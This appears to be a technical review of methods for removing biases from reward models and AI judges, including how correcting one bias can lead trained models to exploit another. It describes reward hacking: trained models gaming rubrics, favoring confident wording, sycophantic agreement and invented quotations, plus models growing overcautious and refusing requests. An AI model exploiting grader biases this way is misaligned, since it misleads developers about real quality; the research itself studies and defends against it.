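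Here g is the score of the good answer, b is the score of the original bad answer, c is the score of each bad answer with a cue, and τ is a constant set to 0.5. If the good answer scores 2 and two bad answers each score 1, the loss is 0.24. If a citation raises one of the bad answers to 3, the loss rises to 2.14, so training pushes that score down strongly.

The table shows the results on JudgeBiasBench. "Ordinary" training used only the original preference data.

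| Grader | Training | Accuracy without cues | Accuracy with cues | Bias sensitivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (Qwen 2.5 7B) | None | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| | Ordinary | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| | Bias-aware | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Reward model (Qwen 2.5 7B) | Ordinary | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
| | Bias-aware | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |
| Reward model (Llama 3.1 8B) | Ordinary | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% |
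| | Bias-aware | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% |

The new data mattered much more than the new loss. For the Qwen reward model, adding the data to ordinary training cut the rate from 33.3% to 14.4%, while switching to the contrastive loss without the data cut it only to 30.4%.

The effect on general accuracy was small. On JudgeBench, one of four general tests, all three graders scored 2.6 to 4.0 points lower than after ordinary training. On the other three tests, the judge lost up to 2.5 points and the reward models gained up to 2.8. Adding more of the new data didn't help. When the judge was trained on as many pairs with cues as ordinary pairs, instead of a quarter as many, its bias sensitivity rate rose slightly, to 11.9%, and its score on another of the general tests fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

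The accuracy figures suggest that the training overcorrected. An unbiased grader should be about equally accurate with and without cues, but these three were 5.0 to 6.5 points more accurate with them. In the training data, the written cues appeared in extra answers that were always bad, so a heading or a citation became a sign of a bad answer. Learning this association raises a grader's score on JudgeBiasBench, which also adds such features only to the worse answer. The benchmark's filter may also have made the edited pairs a little easier, but graders with ordinary training still did much worse on them.

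### Separate outputs for quality and length

A different approach is to let the reward model learn about the cue but keep that knowledge out of the score. An early example is the two-headed reward model that Lichang Chen, Chen Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ODIN*. A head is the final layer that produces a score. In *ODIN*, one head produces a quality score q and the other a length score l. During training, their sum has to predict people's choices:

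preference loss = −log sigmoid((q + l for the preferred answer) − (q + l for the other))

A further term steers length into its own head:

length loss = |correlation of q with length| − correlation of l with length

This term is smallest, at −1, when q is uncorrelated with length and l is perfectly correlated with it. Developers then discard the length head and use only q as the reward. The researchers report that this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. Chatbots trained on q also scored better than others whose responses were the same length, including those trained with an explicit length penalty.

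*ODIN* removes little information about quality if length and quality are nearly unrelated, but it removes more if they are correlated. Suppose true quality has a correlation of 0.3 with length. The best possible score that is uncorrelated with length then has a correlation of √(1 − 0.3²), or 0.95, with true quality. If the correlation between quality and length is 0.6, that figure drops to 0.80. The method also works only for a cue that developers have thought of and can measure.

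### CausalRM

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming the cue. Their reward model, CausalRM, compresses its internal representation of an answer into two sets of features, which I call the scoring features and the leftover features.

 Only the scoring features determine the reward. The leftover features are supposed to hold everything irrelevant, such as length. Training minimizes

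total loss = preference loss + a × information in the scoring features + b × rebuilding error + c × information in the leftover features − d × adversary's loss

The preference loss is the standard Bradley-Terry loss, and a, b, c and d are fixed weights. The information terms limit how much each set can hold. The rebuilding error measures how badly a decoder reconstructs the original representation from both sets, and penalizing this error keeps the model from discarding information. The adversary is a small head that predicts people's choices from the leftover features. It is trained to lower its prediction loss while the rest of the model is trained to raise that loss, which pushes anything useful for predicting choices out of the leftover set.

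On test pairs from the same sources as its training data, CausalRM was right 70.1% of the time in math and 72.3% in dialogue, compared with 67.9% and 70.6% for a standard reward model. On other datasets, it was right 85.6% of the time in math and 62.3% in dialogue, compared with 83.0% and 59.7% for the standard model.

To test for length bias, Yang and colleagues grouped the preferred answers to math problems by length and compared the groups' average rewards. CausalRM's averages hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.03, while the other reward models tended to give longer answers lower rewards. This is encouraging, but harder problems may need longer solutions, so the test doesn't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Comparing each answer with a padded version of itself would separate the two.

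The sycophancy test of CausalRM used a fixed opening phrase, "Sure, here is the response:". The researchers added it to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, then to a random 30% of all answers in the test data. Compared with training and testing on clean data, accuracy on dialogue fell by 11.4 points for the standard reward model and 1.7 points for CausalRM. This shows that CausalRM can resist a misleading pattern that nobody had identified for it. The result is weak evidence about sycophancy in the usual sense, because the phrase doesn't express agreement with any of the user's views.

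It's less clear why the method works. When only one answer in a training pair had the phrase, that answer was preferred 94% of the time. Because the phrase helps predict choices, a model that minimizes the preference loss should use it, and the adversary should push it into the scoring features. The objective doesn't distinguish good reasons for a choice from features that merely correlate with it. The limit on information may provide much of the protection, since InfoRM, an earlier design with such a limit but no leftover features, lost only 4.0 points.

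### Projecting out a direction

Fein and colleagues edited finished reward models without retraining them. Their method assumes that a cue corresponds roughly to one direction in the space of the model's activations, the list of numbers from which the final layer computes the reward. To find the direction for length, they collected activations for verbose and concise correct solutions to the same math problems, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. For hedging, they compared hedged and direct versions of the same answers. If p is the direction and h the activations for a new answer, the edit is

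h′ = h − (p·h)p

Here p·h measures how far h extends along p, and the edit removes that part.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two. Suppose the verbose average minus the concise average is (3, 4). Dividing that vector by its length, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8). Let the reward be twice the first activation plus the second. A concise solution with activations h = (3, 1) gets a reward of 7. Padding moves h two units along p to (4.2, 2.6), which raises the reward to 11. The values of p·h are 2.6 before padding and 4.6 after. Subtracting those multiples of p takes both versions to (1.44, −1.08), where the reward is 1.8, so padding no longer raises the reward.

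The edit can also reduce the reward for real improvements. In the same example, suppose adding a missing step to the solution moves the activations by (1, 0), which raised the reward by 2 before the edit. Part of that move lies along p, so after the edit, adding the step raises the reward by only 0.8.

The table shows the effect on the length and hedging biases that Fein and colleagues had measured. The length gap is accuracy when the correct solution is verbose minus accuracy when it is concise. The hedging loss is how much accuracy falls when the correct answer is hedged. Both are in percentage points and should be at or near zero.

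| Reward model | Length gap before | Length gap after | Hedging loss before | Hedging loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 22.6 | 0.5 |

The method reduced the length gap whether the reward model favored long answers or penalized them. Removing the hedging direction also revealed a useful link between Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy and its preference for direct answers. On academic questions, the model had preferred the direct version of a correct answer almost every time. After the edit, it did so 65.4% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 33.7% of the time when it had not.

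Fein and colleagues also count the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question as an easy bias, though the evidence is weaker than for length or hedging. Averaged over four sets of questions, the edit cut the spread in DeBERTa's accuracy across positions from 22.3 to 6.4 points. For AllenAI-Llama-8B it cut the spread only from 8.3 to 6.9, and for Skywork-Llama-8B it made no difference.

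The edits mostly preserved general accuracy. Combining those for length, position, hedging and stated confidence lowered RewardBench2 scores by 0 to 1.9 points, depending on the reward model. The researchers' statistical test rules out an average loss as large as 5 points. That margin is lenient, since only about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

The length edit also worked when reward models picked the best of 64 answers to the same math question. It cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.076 to 0.007. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, which corrects scores with a curve fitted across all questions, raised it to 0.096. A correction that works across questions can therefore fail among answers to one question. The length edit raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa.

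### Biases that resist projection

Projection did not fix reward models' tendency to agree with the user. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question ("I think the answer is ..."). When the suggestion was wrong, reward models that could identify the right answer without it still often favored the suggested one, from 24% of the time for Skywork-Qwen-8B to 63% for DeBERTa.

Removing the direction for agreement also made graders less likely to benefit from correct suggestions. On reasoning questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B followed wrong suggestions 16.0% of the time after the edit, down from 36.5%. But when it was wrong without a suggestion, a correct one fixed its error 16.8% of the time, down from 57.0%. On math, the edit made AllenAI-Llama-8B follow wrong suggestions more often and benefit from correct ones less often.

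A test of the activations helps explain this. The researchers trained simple classifiers on them and scored the results on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The classifiers scored 0.84 to 1.00 at separating verbose from concise answers, but only 0.49 to 0.77 at separating agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. If a reward model can't determine the correct answer, its activations are much the same whether the user is right or wrong, so an edit can't remove agreement with wrong users and keep agreement with right ones.

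The other resistant bias concerns the style of particular AI models. Fein and colleagues measured whether rewards rose when an answer was more predictable to one language model than to nine others. The correlations were weak on average, about 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher rewards to text typical of Qwen 2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Some of this preference could be justified, because the comparison didn't control for the quality of the answers.

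The evidence that style resists correction is also incomplete. Fein and colleagues report no rewards from before and after projecting style out. Their classifiers detected style in the activations with scores of 0.66 to 0.85, and removing one direction lowered these to between 0.53 and 0.62. Scores for position, which they count as easy to correct, fell to a similar level. They argue that style is too entangled with content for a single correction, which is plausible, but they have not tested it directly.

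### Fixing the values of individual neurons

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons instead of a direction. They chose five cues a program can count: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold type. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they found the neurons whose activity rose or fell most consistently with each cue. When the reward model scores a new answer, the method replaces those neurons' values with their medians, so they no longer vary with the cue.

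They tested their method on two reward models, changing 1.7% of the neurons in GRM (2 billion parameters) and 0.085% in FsfairX (7 billion). The table compares the method's results on RewardBench with those of a fixed length penalty and *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*.

| Reward model and method | Better answer longer | Better answer shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, unedited | 89.9% | 89.3% | 89.0% |
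| Length penalty | 88.1% | 91.0% | 89.1% |
| Post-hoc calibration | 90.6% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Neuron edit | 90.2% | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| FsfairX, unedited | 95.1% | 77.9% | 86.7% |
| Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 89.7% |
| Post-hoc calibration | 93.5% | 86.0% | 90.1% |
| Neuron edit | 95.3% | 78.0% | 86.8% |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that their edit avoids the usual trade-off, in which accuracy improves on one kind of pair and falls on the other. That's true here, but mainly because the edit changed so little. It left FsfairX's clear preference for long answers almost intact, while the cruder corrections removed about half of the gap and raised overall accuracy by at least 3 points. When FsfairX chose between new answers for a training set, it picked the longer one 63.2% of the time before the edit and 63.4% after.

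Part of the problem may be that the neurons were chosen because they correlate with length across answers to different questions, so some may respond to detail or to the kind of question instead. Fein and colleagues compared long and short answers to the same question, which isolates length better.

### Choosing between the methods

The table compares what each method requires and what it puts at risk.

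| Method | What developers must specify | Data | Legitimate signal at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crome | The qualities that matter | Preference pairs and AI-written variants | Qualities missing from the list |
| Bias-aware training | The cues | Preference pairs and AI-written bad answers | Good answers that have the cue |
| *ODIN* | One measurable cue | Preference pairs and answer lengths | Quality that goes with length |
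| CausalRM | Nothing | Preference pairs | Subtle qualities lost in compression |
| Projection | The cue | A few hundred contrasting pairs | Quality that shares the cue's direction |
| Neuron edit | Measurable cues | 500 examples | Content carried by the same neurons |

Crome and CausalRM are attractive because developers rarely know every cue in advance. But general training may not protect against specific cues. Zhou and colleagues also trained the Qwen reward model on data from *OffsetBias*, which consists of appealing answers with serious errors but doesn't target their twelve cues one by one. With the same loss function, that data lowered the bias sensitivity rate from 33.3% to 29.6%, while their own data lowered it to 14.4%. Their own data covered the same kinds of cue as the test, so the comparison shows the value of identifying the right cues, but it doesn't show how well either dataset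 protects against cues that neither covers. The comparison also didn't include Crome or CausalRM.

Projection is the best method to try first for a simple, known cue in a finished reward model. It needs little data, and developers can undo it or apply it at partial strength, which can matter a good deal. Fein and colleagues measured how well reward models matched stated confidence to correctness, before and after removing directions for confidence. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.33 when they removed half of the component along each direction, but fell to 0.10 when they removed all of it. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, full removal worked best and raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39.

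These experiments didn't test either editing method on judges, and a judge's written verdict doesn't come from a single score that developers can correct in the same way. For judges, the evidence is better for bias-aware training, as long as the training data also includes good answers with headings, citations and confident wording.

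## How removing one bias can strengthen another

Researchers tested most of the methods in the previous section on fixed sets of answers. When a grader supplies the reward in training, the answers it scores soon change, because the model being trained shifts towards whatever the grader overvalues. Suppose developers remove a reward model's preference for long answers but don't notice that it also prefers confident wording. The model being trained can still raise its reward by sounding confident. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases like this, where correcting one bias leads the trained model to exploit another.

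### What training does with the remaining bias

Reinforcement learning from a grader's scores usually includes a penalty for departing from the model's starting behavior. If training reaches the best possible balance between the two, the share of each kind of answer follows a simple formula:

share after training ∝ share before training × e^(score / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. When β is small, even small differences in score change the model a lot.

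Suppose a model's answers are either long or short and either hedged or confident. The grader adds 1 point for length and 1 for confidence, and β is 1. Long, hedged answers make up 40% of answers before training, so their weight is 0.4 × e, or 1.09. Long, confident answers make up 10% but get both points, so their weight is 0.1 × e², or 0.74. Each type's share after training is its weight divided by the sum of all four weights.

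| Answers | Before training | Trained with both bonuses | Trained without the length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, hedged | 40% | 36.1% | 21.5% |
| Short, confident | 40% | 36.1% | 58.5% |
| Long, confident | 10% | 24.5% | 14.6% |
| Short, hedged | 10% | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| All long answers | 50% | 60.6% | 36.1% |
| All confident answers | 50% | 60.6% | 73.1% |

Removing the grader's length bonus cuts the share of long answers from 61% to 36%, as intended, but raises the share of confident answers from 61% to 73%, even though the confidence bonus stays at 1 point. The length bonus had kept the share of confident answers lower because most of this model's long answers were hedged.

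How removing the length bonus affects confidence depends on the starting model. If length and confidence are unrelated at the start, with 25% of answers in each of the four combinations, 73% of answers are confident after training, with or without the bonus. If long answers are mostly confident at the start (40% of answers are long and confident, 40% short and hedged), removing the bonus lowers the share of confident answers after training from 83% to 73%.

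Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter on average than those that didn't. Penalizing length could therefore push a model towards agreeing with users, although the association disappeared when the models gave only a yes-or-no verdict.

### A taxonomy of outcomes

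Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a model trained with the original grader to one trained with the corrected grader. They check whether the true quality of the answers changed, and whether any spurious feature changed other than the one the correction targeted.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
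| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the correction was too strong, in which case a weaker one may help. It can also happen because the target feature carried real information about quality, and then the correction may not help at any strength.

They add another category for corrections whose outcome depends on the data used to estimate the bias. In one of their simulations, the grader's reward first falls and then rises as answers get longer. A correction fitted to short answers therefore adds a length bonus, while one fitted to answers of average length adds a length penalty. With everything else the same, the first correction leads to contaminated success and the second to harmful substitution.

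### Why a fixed test set can't separate them

Developers normally test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the developers know the true quality of every answer in the set.

Their proof uses one grader, one test set and four starting models. Each answer has a length, a second spurious feature (called confidence here) and a quality, all measured on a common scale. The grader adds up all three, and the correction removes length. Since the grader, the correction and the test set are always the same, any score based on them must be the same too. But the starting models differ in how length relates to the other features. When β is 1, removing the length bonus changes the average of another feature by minus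 its correlation with length:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Confidence falls in the substitution row. Substitution in this taxonomy means any change in another spurious feature, including one that most people would welcome. The theorem doesn't depend on the direction of the change. If the correlation with confidence were −0.5 instead of 0.5, confidence would rise and the rest of the argument would still work.

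The proof applies only when the test answers come from somewhere other than the starting model. If developers test on the starting model's own answers and know β, they can estimate what training will do by multiplying each answer's weight by e^(score / β). In the four-answer example, this calculation would predict the rise to 73% without training. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the starting model almost never writes, since the sample will contain few or none of them.

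The formula also assumes that training reaches its optimum, which real training may not do. The theorem shows that test scores can fail to separate the outcomes, but not how often they do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which ten reward models' accuracy on a standard test predicted how well they worked in practice, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for picking the best of several answers and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Fixed tests are therefore informative, but they leave a good deal about how well reward models work in practice unexplained.

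A companion theorem states that developers can tell which outcome occurred by measuring true quality and the other spurious features in both trained models' answers. This is nearly true by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes. In practice, it is hard to measure true quality and to know which features to track.

### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, on general requests. The grader was Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested, with a penalty for length:

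reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The researchers trained four models at each of three penalty strengths (λ = 0, 4 and 8), using different random seeds. They then tested the models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. They also used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and a test in which the user challenges the model's answer.

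| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Right answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

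With the strongest penalty, answers became shorter, stated confidence rose and TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. MMLU accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the penalty had worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy about where they had started, so the penalty must have caused the changes in both. The smaller changes at λ = 4 could be due to chance.

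Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution of confidence for length. Their explanation is plausible because Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model strongly penalizes hedging, even in correct answers, and a length penalty further encourages a model to drop its hedges. The reward model also has other weaknesses that a model could exploit. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) audited it and found that 10 of 17 candidate features raised its scores although a stronger AI judge rated them undesirable. These 10 included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

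But the trained models' stated confidence rose only slightly. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and 15 of those 19 extra points came from lower accuracy. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the drop in accuracy, or whether the models had begun to refuse more questions. They also measured confidence with a quiz that asks for a numerical probability, which is quite different from the chatbot answers the models were rewarded for.

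The penalty may also have introduced a bias against long answers instead of just removing the bias toward them. Training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens without the penalty, but shortened them by 22 tokens with the strongest one. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the penalty had exactly canceled the reward model's length preference.

One small model, one reward model and one set of training requests can't show how common the problem is. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. The best additional evidence comes from Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied the same kind of penalty to three larger models. The models' win rates still declined late in training as they became too cautious and refused requests, but Miao and colleagues didn't compare these refusals with those of models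 trained without the penalty. The experiments so far are good evidence that a length penalty can cause damage that the usual checks miss, but weaker evidence that the damage comes from a shift to another bias.

### Corrections that lose useful detail

A length correction can also do harm without any substitution, by removing credit for detail that readers want. This is the concern of Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. They trained reward models on WebGPT comparisons and tested two corrections: balancing the training data by length, and *ODIN*, which separates quality from length. They also tested their own method, in which an extra part of the reward model reads the question and decides how much length should count:

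score = quality score + weight for this question × length score

The table shows each reward model's errors, split by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter answer. The last two columns describe chatbots trained with each reward model. GPT-4o compared each chatbot's answers with those of the chatbot trained without a correction, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors, longer answer preferred | Errors, shorter answer preferred | Chatbot's average length | Chatbot's wins and losses |
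|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 | 25%, 45% |
| *ODIN* | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 | 28%, 31% |
| Question-dependent | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 | 37%, 28% |

Balancing the data made the chatbot's answers clearly worse and much shorter than the 198 tokens they averaged before reinforcement learning. On requests where people had preferred the longer answer, this chatbot won 20% of comparisons and lost 56%. GPT-4o didn't favor padding in Soumik's test, so these losses are more likely due to missing detail than to a bias toward length.

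The drop in overall accuracy is stronger evidence of overcorrection than the two columns of errors, because relying less on length usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. But the drop shows only that length helped to predict people's choices, which may have been biased. Bu and colleagues tracked no spurious feature except length, so their results fit either overcorrection or harmful substitution.

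Lamparth and colleagues found similar problems when they retested two published length corrections on five reward models. They had each model pick the best of several answers, a mild form of optimization. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* cut the average correlation between length and reward across AlpacaEval questions from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B fell from 0.065 to −0.138. The answers that model chose after the correction won only 48.2% of length-controlled comparisons with those it chose before. On math problems, the correction lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

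*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* reports better length-controlled win rates after reinforcement learning with several combinations of models. Both this result and the one from Lamparth and colleagues could be right, because their test used one setting for all five reward models, and tuning it to each model might have helped.

The other correction, the projection method by Fein and colleagues, improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models. For the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, projection nearly removed the bias it targeted, moving the correlation among answers to the same question from −0.061 to −0.011, but the chosen answers got worse, winning only 46.2% of comparisons.

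### What published corrections report

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference training and found that none reports enough evidence to show success by their definition. In five, true quality fell in at least one reported setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the retest above. Another 12 report that the trained model's answers improved, but not whether other spurious features changed. The remaining 13 don't measure the quality of the trained model's answers.

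The corrections may still have worked. A developer who cares only about better answers may reasonably accept the twelve reported improvements if the quality measure is sound, since both success and contaminated success raise quality. But if the judge that measured the improvement also scores confident answers higher, harmful substitution could look like success. None of the surveyed works measured how confident the trained model's answers were.

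### Graders used only for evaluation

When a grader only evaluates finished answers, no model is trained to exploit the grader's remaining biases, but removing one bias can still expose another. Suppose two chatbots write equally good answers, one long and hedged, the other short and confident. A grader that adds 1 point for length and 1 for confidence scores them equally. Without the length bonus, the confident chatbot leads by 1 point and would win 73% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula. The ranking becomes less accurate because the two biases had canceled each other out.

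Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyzes this problem for simple classifiers that rely on shortcuts, meaning features that predict the right label in training but not reliably elsewhere. In this model, a classifier gets a case right if

weight of real evidence + shortcuts pointing the right way − shortcuts pointing the wrong way > 0

Suppose a grader gives real evidence of an answer's quality a weight of 2, references 3 and length 1.5. It adds a feature's weight when the feature favors the answer, subtracts it otherwise, and accepts answers with a positive total. A good, long answer without references gets 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, so the grader accepts it. If developers remove the length shortcut, the total drops to −1 and the grader wrongly rejects the answer. A good, short answer without references, which had the lowest total of any good answer, rises from −2.5 to −1 but is still rejected.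 Alavi proves that removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst-affected group, although it can lower accuracy on others.

Developers also only have to remove enough shortcuts for the real evidence to outweigh the rest combined. In the example, removing references would be enough, because 2 is more than 1.5, but removing length would not. This is a good reason to correct the strongest bias first. It applies less well to training, where even a bonus too small to reverse a verdict can change what a model learns to write. Real graders may also combine features in more complicated ways than addition.

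The theorem about fixed test sets is less of a problem for evaluation, because the operator already has the answers to be graded and can test the grader on a sample of them. The operator should repeat the test when new models join the leaderboard. Evaluation becomes more like training if developers use leaderboard scores to choose between versions of a model, because they are then selecting for whatever the grader overvalues.

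### Recommended checks

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected grader by using it. The following checks are based mainly on their list:

- Use the original and corrected graders to pick the best of several answers, or in a short training run, and compare the results.
- Measure features that the correction didn't target, at least length, stated confidence and agreement with the user.
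- Repeat the comparison with starting models from at least two families.
- Check correlations among answers to the same question, since the model in training competes with its own other answers to that question.
- Estimate the bias from at least two sources of judgments, such as people and AI judges.
- If quality falls, try the correction at partial strength. If no strength helps, the correction is probably removing something useful.
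- Report the spread of scores before and after the correction. Doubling every score leaves all rankings the same but has the same effect on training as halving β. In the four-answer example without the length bonus, it would raise the share of confident answers from 73% to 88%.

Quality should be measured independently of the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a trained model that beat its starting version when strong judges used the rubric, but lost to it when similar judges compared the answers without the rubric. The model had learned to meet the listed criteria at the expense of qualities the rubric left out, such as conciseness. Better judges alone couldn't have fixed this, because they would still have been using the same incomplete rubric.

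Developers can also look for problems during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the model's answers to a separate set of requests every 20 steps, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the model is learning to tailor its answers to the training judge. The method also records the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger one rejects, which can help locate the problem. The gap won't reveal a bias that both judges share.

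A controlled experiment could test substitution more directly than the length penalty did. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed in which researchers plant known biases in a grader and observe how models learn to exploit them during training. Researchers could use it to plant two biases of known strength, remove one, and measure how much more the trained model relies on the other. Repeating this with starting models in which the features these biases favor are positively related, negatively related or unrelated would test the theory's central prediction.
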